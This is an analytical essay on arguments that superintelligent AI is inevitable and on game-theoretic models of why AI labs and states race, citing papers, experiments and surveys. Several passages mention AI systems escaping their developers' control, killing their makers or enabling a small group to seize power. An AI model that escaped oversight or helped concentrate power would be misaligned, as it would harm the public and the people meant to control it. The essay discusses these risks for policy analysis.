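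Barnett and colleagues take human cloning most seriously as a counterexample, because it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has done it. They answer that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit, whereas efforts to prevent a technology fail when it gives quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up was not decisive enough. Someone could answer this objection by ranking technologies by their military and economic value, without knowing which ones societies had restrained, and then checking whether societies had pursued all the highest-ranked ones.

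Competition also favours only technologies that help whoever adopts them. Developers gain nothing by being first to build an AI system that escapes their control and kills them, and a rival who understood this would feel no pressure to copy them. Rivals would feel that pressure, however, if the system were profitable for several years before anything went wrong, or if they thought the danger was exaggerated.

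The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is the technological completion conjecture. As EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* words it, all important basic capabilities that some physically possible technology could provide "will eventually be obtained", provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and different machines may provide it. The conjecture sets no deadline, so it is consistent with very long gaps in development. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen made a geared device that calculated the movements of the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

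No observation could refute the claim, because any missing capability might still turn up. A counterexample would be a civilization that did science forever but refused to develop one particular capability. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, replying to Mechanize, thinks such a civilization is possible. In his view, humanity is not very coordinated at present, but its ability to act deliberately has been growing, and a civilization that acted intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. That would take more coordination than anyone has yet seen.

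Bostrom argued that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. For instance, it would be better to have defences against nanotechnology weapons before many countries have the weapons.

### Capability, date, form and use

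When people say that a technology is inevitable, they may mean that someone will acquire the capability, that it will arrive at about a certain date, that it will take a certain form, or that people will use it in a certain way. Suppose an engineer in 1840 had predicted that people would one day light their cities with electricity. The engineer would have been right to call the capability inevitable, because Michael Faraday had already shown how to produce a current by moving a magnet near a wire, and someone would almost certainly have put that discovery to use eventually.

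Even if electricity was inevitable, when it arrived, how it was generated and what it was used for could still vary. American cities had electric light in the 1880s, but about nine in ten American farms had none in the mid-1930s, because private companies saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. A federal loan programme then helped to connect most of them within about twenty years. Norway makes nearly all its electricity from falling water and France makes most of its electricity in nuclear reactors, while Poland relied on coal for decades. Several American states built electric chairs, but most countries never did. Much of the damage to the climate came from how electricity was generated, and someone who thought in 1840 that electricity was inevitable had no reason to think that coal smoke was inevitable too.

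Much of the dispute about AI is over the date. Someone can believe that machines will one day outperform people at nearly everything and still care whether safety researchers have five years or fifty. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the supply of computing power sets the date. They estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, which fits their view that inventions follow soon after they become possible. But the supply of computing power only sets the earliest possible date. Drago lists decisions that brought AI forward. Wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit, without expecting a return. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it could have kept the design secret. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, according to Drago,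 most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago reckons that such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that number, but it is hard to argue that the choices made no difference.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about the form AI will take. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. This argument does not depend on the history of the wheel, and it is plausible wherever human labour is the bottleneck and customers care only about the result.

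Drago replies that talented people are scarce enough to affect which kind of AI gets built. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, was refused, and had to raise the offer to $1.5 billion. Drago also expects a large market for tools that help people keep their jobs. Scarcity does give researchers influence for now, but they will lose it if AI systems take over the research. The market for helpful tools may also shrink, since people who have already lost their jobs can't pay much. Drago recognizes this difficulty and concludes that such tools should be built now.

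Barnett and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They write that a transformative technology cannot be given up, but that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." Most people who want to slow AI down are asking for delay or regulation.

Even if automation is inevitable, it does not follow that anyone should welcome it. Barnett and colleagues welcome it for the medical cures and the wealth, but they need a separate argument for that. *Water Above the Ocean* also takes a determinist view, but warns that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens will have to rely on their rulers' kindness, or on whatever power people have when nobody needs their labour.

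### The argument for AI, premise by premise

Applied to superintelligence, the argument usually runs as follows.

1. It is feasible.
2. Many actors want it.
3. None of them can stop the others.
4. Therefore somebody will build it soon.

The easiest premise to accept is that AI is feasible. Human brains are physical objects that think, and no known law of nature makes them the best possible ones. The disagreement is about how to build AI. Two leading Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, argue that true general intelligence will need a body to interact with the physical world, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If they are right, the work may take longer than a company that trains only language models expects. An argument that AI is coming soon therefore has to assume that it is feasible with methods researchers already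 have or will have shortly.

"Many actors want it" is true of AI in general, since nearly every government and large company wants some, but far fewer are trying to build superintelligence. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In The Wire China, however, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that Beijing is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. They say it wants AI in factories, shops and offices to help the economy grow, and that the race to AGI is between American companies.

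Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

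On the other hand, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and governments can change their plans before they publish the changes. The evidence shows that China's leaders had not committed to an all-out race by the spring of 2026, but it is a poor guide to what they would do if they came to believe that the United States was about to win one.

The number of serious builders matters because an inevitability claim is supposed to hold whatever any one of them decides. If a thousand groups were close to superintelligence, one group quitting would hardly affect when it arrived. But only a handful of companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars between them, and if two or three withdrew, superintelligence could be delayed by years, because the remaining companies would have less money in total and fewer rivals to fear.

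The premise that nobody can stop the others is doubtful, because frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips and very few companies can make them. The most advanced factories are in Taiwan, as TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* notes, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this concentration makes computing power an unusually good means of governing AI. Governments can detect large data centres, count chips, and block their supply. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and it could also restrict American companies, which are subject to its laws.

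Barnett and colleagues would reply that people get around such controls. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Lawfare similarly argues that rivals rapidly copy knowledge about AI. But encryption software costs nothing to copy, while a chip factory costs billions and takes years to build. Chip controls are therefore much better at slowing the training of a new frontier model than at stopping people from using a copy of an existing one. They will also weaken if researchers learn to train good models with fewer chips.

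Using the chokepoint in chip supply may also be dangerous. TIME describes an exercise in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a crisis between the United States and China. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. So far, the United States has used chip controls to get ahead of China in AI. The controls show that a government can slow a rival down, but they don't make the technology less likely while that government's own companies are speeding up.

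The premise is also ambiguous. "None can stop the others" may mean that no single actor can do it, or that they can't do it even together. The first reading is nearly true, apart from the few countries that control chips, but the conclusion needs the second, which doesn't follow from the first. One passenger on a crowded ferry can't correct its list by walking across the deck, but forty might. Whether rivals would agree to move together depends on their incentives and on how much they trust each other, and none of the four arguments for inevitability settles that.

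The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than inevitability. If superintelligence is feasible with present methods, and the few companies and governments able to build or block it do not agree on restraint, somebody will probably build it soon. This forecast is alarming, but it depends on decisions that a few hundred people could make differently.

### What happens when people believe it

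*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. It warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, and could increase the risk of conflict. Even a false belief that a race is under way can have these effects. If officials in Washington think that Beijing is racing, they may remove safety rules to keep ahead. Officials in Beijing may then conclude that Washington is racing and begin a project they had not planned, making the original belief true.

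Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race was largely imaginary from the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the core of the argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the race story is in the West, and many of them stand to gain from it through investments or looser regulation.

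A Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples of American companies invoking competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

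These examples show that companies find the story useful, but not that it is false, and "fiction" is too strong a word for all of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves expect rivalry between the two countries in AI, as in other fields, and say that Chinese models had matched the best Western ones in 2024. The fictional part is the claim that both governments are racing to one finish line, after which the winner rules. Lawfare adds that there is no finish line, because military capabilities go on accumulating. The claim still had consequences. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials about AI "came back to China". One participant in a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of the American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Computer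 Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* covers a set of essays from Cambridge whose contributors think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the criticism of the race to its goal, AGI, which it calls "the argument to end all arguments". If a machine that can cure diseases and solve climate change is coming soon, objections about electricity, copyright or jobs seem petty, and anyone who raises them seems to be delaying the cures. This is a fair criticism of a company that uses AGI to avoid ordinary questions, but it isn't evidence about how close AGI is. Someone who thinks AGI is close and dangerous has even more reason to ask questions.

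*Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), by William Lamb, Giulio Mattioli and their colleagues, sorts arguments that accept climate change as a problem but counsel inaction into four groups. One group, "surrender", includes the claim that change is impossible, because serious cuts in emissions would go against human nature or the way people live, and the claim that it is already too late. Barnett and colleagues make a version of the first claim when they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but never turn back. Unlike most people who despair about the climate, they welcome the outcome they describe as inevitable. Some changes really are impossible, so classifying an argument as surrender identifies its likely effect on an audience without showing whether it is correct.

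### How people come to like what they expect

Calling a technology inevitable could also weaken opposition by making people like the outcome more. The psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave 288 people differing information about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win, and asked how desirable each man's presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate more favourably when his victory seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. People without a party did not. In a second study, with 203 students, the researchers varied the likelihood of changes in tuition fees. The students also came to prefer what they expected, provided that the change was large enough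 to matter to them.

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin looked for the same tendency outside the laboratory. She ran field studies of three changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, restrictions on smoking in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People knew each change was coming, but they rationalized it more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. San Franciscans, for example, viewed the bottle ban more favorably once it was in force.

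These results apply only partly to AI. Voters in 2000 knew that one of two men would be president within months, whereas someone who hears that superintelligence is inevitable has no date and no clear idea of what it would be like. Nobody in these studies faced a threat to their life. The experiments also measured how much people liked an outcome, and people may stop trying to prevent something they still hate. Laurin's results suggest that opposition would soften mostly after AI has changed people's lives, which is a reason to expect rules to be easier to pass before then. The recent survey that Sandle describes is some evidence against a strong effect among AI researchers, who presumably hear claims of inevitability more often than most people. Over half of the respondents still favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI.

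### Whether a discouraging forecast can be true

Someone who believes that AI is inevitable can reply that the effects of a belief have no bearing on whether it is true. A forecaster who predicts a storm on Saturday will discourage people planning a village fete, but they would be foolish to accuse the forecaster of defeatism. If superintelligence is coming, it is better to know, because people can then work on making it safe instead of wasting their efforts on preventing it.

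People can believe a technology is inevitable and still work to make it arrive sooner. Mechanize ends its essay by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago suspects that the company doesn't believe its own forecast, because people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything. This is not a good answer to the forecast, since a person can be sure that a parcel will arrive and still pay for faster delivery. The invitation does show that Mechanize has a motive for discouraging opponents and thinks the date can still change.

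A weather forecast does not affect whether a storm arrives, but a prediction that a bank will fail can make even a sound bank fail, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Forecasts about AI include both kinds. Beliefs cannot change whether a physical system can outthink people, but they can affect whether anyone builds one by 2030, because that depends on what investors, engineers and governments expect each other to do. A forecaster who assumes that the present lack of coordination will continue, and persuades everyone that coordination is hopeless, helps make the forecast accurate.

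A forecaster can be honest about a gloomy estimate by stating the conditions it depends on. A hypothetical forecast might give superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving within ten years if the United States and China reach no agreement, and a 30% chance if they do. A government could learn from such a forecast how much an agreement would lower the chance. Calling superintelligence inevitable leaves out this information, even if the speaker is right about the chance without an agreement.

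## Why rivals continue when all might prefer to slow down

Jacob Coxon says people at Anthropic race because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Whether that is a good reason depends on what each company gains or loses by holding back, both when others hold back and when they don't. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game theorist lists each player's options and the payoff (the value to that player) of every combination of choices. The theorist then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may still be terrible for everyone.

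### Ten countries and two labs

Suppose ten countries each decide whether to emit one unit of carbon dioxide. Each unit is worth 3 to the country that emits it and does damage of 10, which all ten share equally. A country that emits gains 3 and bears 1 of the damage from its own unit, so it is 2 better off than if it had held back, however many of the others emit. If all ten emit, each gains 3 and bears 10, which leaves each of them 7 worse off than if nobody had emitted. A country that holds back while the other nine emit loses 9.

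This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which not cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all cooperated. Every country is tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Better climate science would not change the outcome, because these countries already know exactly how much damage they do. The damage would have to rise from 10 to over 30 before a country's own share exceeded what it gains by emitting. Cheap clean energy is an easier solution. Once a country's gain from burning fuel instead of using clean energy falls below 1, it will stop without any agreement.

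Now suppose two AI labs can each race or pace. Pacing means improving AI capabilities more slowly, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets 50. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 80 and the pacing lab gets 10. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 45, since racing is expensive and neither pulls ahead. But if either lab races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster in which each lab loses 100.

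A lab that races against a pacing rival can expect

80(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 80 − 180*q*

and it would get 50 by pacing. Racing is better only if 80 − 180*q* > 50, which means that *q* must be below 1/6.

If its rival races, the lab can expect 45(1 − *q*) − 100*q* from racing and 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* from pacing, where *q* is the probability of disaster. Racing is better by 35(1 − *q*), which is positive unless disaster is certain. The lab can't remove the risk by slowing down, because the rival is already running it, so the lab might as well compete.

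When *q* is below 1/6, racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1/6 they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will. Both labs pacing and both labs racing are then equilibria.

| One lab's expected payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, if *q* is 10% | 50 | −1 |
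| Race, if *q* is 10% | 62 | 30.5 |
| Pace, if *q* is 25% | 50 | −17.5 |
| Race, if *q* is 25% | 35 | 8.75 |

The prizes and the labs' desire to win are the same in both halves of the table, and only the risk differs. Which game the labs are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk as well as their rivalry. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe spans the threshold between the two games, but the payoffs here are invented, and different ones would move that threshold.

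Even in an assurance game, where each lab prefers to slow down if its rival does, neither may do so. A lab should slow down only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the confidence it needs falls as the risk rises. When the risk is just above 1/6, it needs to be nearly certain. At a risk of 25%, it needs to think its rival is at least 64% likely to slow down, and at 50%, at least 23% likely.

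The labs may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts *q* at 5% and the other at 30%. The optimistic lab will race, and the worried lab can predict this. By its own estimate, the worried lab then expects a payoff of 1.5 from racing and −23 from pacing, so it races too, even though it believes the race carries a 30% risk of disaster. Coxon described Anthropic in roughly this way. Convincing one lab of the danger therefore achieves little if its rival remains unconvinced.

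### How much safety to give up

Real developers have more options than racing or slowing down, because they can skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s* the AI works, and the winner gets 1 while each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

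Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *seε*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so that

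*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so expects less harm from its own recklessness. At half that enmity, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

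More information usually raises the risk of disaster. For two bitter rivals with *μ* = 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to drop precautions until the rival no longer finds overtaking worth the risk. This happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival ends up with a 90% chance of disaster.

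Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

In the model, every team must build AI, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival the team hates, so such a team has nothing to lose by gambling. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Two states each choose to race or to pause and maximize safety. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, the paper's formulas make racing the only equilibrium when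 that harm is less than about 0.8 times the value of winning. Between 0.8 and 2.2 times, the states are in an assurance game. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does, partly because a state that pauses may still win, and its AI will then be safe.

Most people would say that extinction would harm a country more than 2.2 times as much as victory would benefit it. But the model is a poor guide to what any actual government would do, because halving the uncertainty moves the two boundaries to about 1.6 and 8.9. Two of its seven developers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model does add a possibility that is absent from the symmetrical games, which is that a state well ahead can pause without losing its lead, while one that is behind may see that pause as its only chance to win.

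### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each company trusts the others to cooperate. It expects to gain a lot if they all cooperate (shared upside), to lose little if it cooperates alone (low exposure), and to gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival (low advantage). It also expects, like the others, to suffer if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

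Most of these correspond to a number in the two-lab game. At a risk of 10%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma because a lab that races alone expects 62, more than it would if both paced. If customers or governments penalized a lone racer, cutting its prize from 80 to 65, it would expect 48.5, and pacing would become the better reply to a pacing rival. Low exposure instead reduces how confident a lab must be that its rival will pace before it paces too. If the risk is 25% and a pacing lab whose rival races gets 40 instead of 10, perhaps because it can license the rival's technology, the required confidence drops from 64% to 20%.

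A shared downside does not by itself make rivals hold back. The ten countries suffer badly when they all emit, but each emits anyway because its own restraint would not protect it from the emissions of the other nine.

### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

Some disasters happen only past a certain point, so one player's restraint can save the whole group. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this helps groups cooperate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into forty groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a non-binding group target and made non-binding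 pledges of their own.

Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of them reached it. In each of the two that failed, one student gave far less than they had pledged. Ten of the twenty groups faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20, and all ten reached the threshold. The other twenty groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. They gave about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups with a known threshold. Disaster was certain in 16 of them and at least 80% likely in the other four, where it also occurred.

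The prices explain the difference. If the other nine students give 15 chips each and the threshold is 150, the tenth student can spend €6 on 15 chips to avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, who also gets a €0.05 return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from the same chip. Uncertainty about the threshold turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The students still made generous pledges, but more than three quarters of those facing an uncertain threshold gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew the threshold.

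By the same arithmetic, a group can tolerate only limited uncertainty, because a €1 chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested narrower and wider ranges. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four groups out of ten gave enough to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a threshold between 140 and 160, or between 135 and 165, all ten groups failed in each case. The paper reports 500 students, but its results for the known threshold and for the 100–200 range match the 2012 results, so the new evidence probably comes from only 300 students.

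The players were students who played once for small sums and could not respond to a broken promise, whereas governments and companies deal with each other for years. Even so, the sharp drop between two similar ranges closely matches the theory, so better forecasts may not improve cooperation until they are very accurate.

### Which condition AI resembles

AI looks much more like the game with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold at all. Researchers also disagree about how bad losing control would be, but the experiments suggest that this disagreement harms cooperation less than not knowing where the danger starts.

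The two-lab game doesn't show this difficulty, because all of its risk arrives as soon as either lab races. Suppose each lab can speed up in small steps. Each step shifts 3 points of expected prize from the rival to the lab that takes it, and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 150 points. The added risk lowers the lab's expected payoff by 1.5 points, so the step is worth taking. If the labs take twenty steps each, their gains cancel out, the chance of disaster rises by 40 percentage points, and each lab is 60 points worse off. A 40% risk is far above 1/6, yet the labs are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because each step gains the lab that takes it more than that lab loses from the added risk.

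*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs facing this kind of gradual risk. The model's numbers come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

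The labs in the model race towards a probable catastrophe because each one counts only the part of the added danger that falls on itself, and because racing improves its odds of winning. The contest to win accounts for most of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it first closes over 90% of that gap, or 65% when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed. Because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, the model isn't evidence that real labs would accept such odds. It is more useful for comparing remedies. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone reduces risk much less than a rule for all three, since its rivals slow only part of the way. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Real open releases are late and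 incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

Governments could set their own threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Unlike crossing the threshold in the experiments, exceeding that limit would carry no automatic penalty, so a treaty would have to impose one.

### Whether the prize for coming first is decisive

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually think that the winner takes everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable. He pointed to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thought addressed a far easier problem. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI.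 A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. Those who fear AI think that building a superintelligence is the same as using it, and that the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

The essay answers with a general version of the 1/6 calculation. Let *W* be what a lone racer gains if all goes well and *D* what it loses in a disaster, both compared with mutual restraint. Racing against a restrained rival pays only if

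*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

In the two-lab game, *W* is 30 and *D* is 150, so the threshold is 1/6. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The loser's payoff does not affect the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible. If a lone pacer got −90 instead of 10, the threshold would still be 1/6. This is a good reply to the claim that fear of losing makes a prisoner's dilemma unavoidable, but the fear still matters. At a risk of 25%, the same change means that a lab would need to be 87% rather than 64% confident that its rival will pace before doing so itself. Ash is therefore right that a winner-takes-all prize would make restraint fragile, though wrong about when restraint becomes possible. The essay itself says that the hard part is verification and assurance.

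The size of *W* also depends on whose payoff it is. As one reader of the essay pointed out, somebody who would otherwise die of old age may see the early arrival of superintelligence as a chance to live indefinitely. An ageing executive with that hope could face a prisoner's dilemma even when a government facing the same level of risk is in an assurance game.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, questioned the arms race comparison in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gets the weapons, but a developer gains nothing by winning a race to build an AI that kills its makers.

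In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival expecting defeat has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system strong enough to overwhelm the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow the democracy that built it. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can spy on the project will keep up, and one that can't may decide to bomb the data centres.

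They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low only because racing alone is worth so little, and people who expect a decisive prize would value racing alone much more highly.

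Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which American leaders consider as bad as extinction. A government that puts national survival first will accept the 10% risk of losing control to avoid the 20% risk of a Chinese superintelligence. An agreement that reduced China's chance below 10% would reverse the decision, so the decision depends heavily on whether each state can check what the other is doing.

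Their argument is about states, but a company can have good commercial reasons to race even if winning would bring far less than a decisive advantage, since a year's lead in sales may be worth billions.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues the opposite, that racing is every developer's best choice and that AI is far harder to coordinate than climate change. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint. But a drone doesn't threaten to destroy the army that builds it, so *q* is close to zero and everyone in this dispute would expect a race.

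*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a more careful argument for pessimism. It argues that climate cooperation gets easier as the damage accumulates and becomes visible to everyone, and as countries meet repeatedly. An AI race, by contrast, may have only one round, a lead may grow instead of shrinking, and outsiders can't see a lab's safety failures. The essay allows for one way out, since public evidence of AI systems escaping control could convince the racers that there is nothing to win. The break-ins that Samuel Marks described are evidence of that kind, but they are far from enough to determine *q*.

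### Rivals who can respond to each other

In most of these games the players choose once. Real labs can change speed from month to month, and they can react when a rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, begin with a single choice and then repeat it. Two countries develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Arriving first is worth *A*, arriving second is worth *B*, and acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. If *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats an accelerating rival, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

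(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game when *c* is larger. With a prize gap of 80 and *x* at 25%, for instance, the dividing line is a shared cost of 20.

In the repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary progress in AI. Each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat can sustain cooperation even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the countries earn more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat becomes less effective as AGI becomes more likely to arrive, because the final prize matters more, and this is a reason to make an agreement early.

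In the two-lab game, two racers never have a reason to stop, but in a more recent model they sometimes do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, which are all they care about. When this hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. When it is moderate, the firms may settle into either. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

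Selfish firms can stop racing without a treaty if they expect the danger to be great enough. The leading firm largely determines the danger for both, so it has reason to pause once the added risk from a further gain in capability would outweigh the added profit. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by about 20% a year and that pacing, at half the speed, gives about 10%. Both would be better off pacing permanently once the risk from racing exceeded roughly 10% a year. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead, so pacing may become stable at a different level of risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

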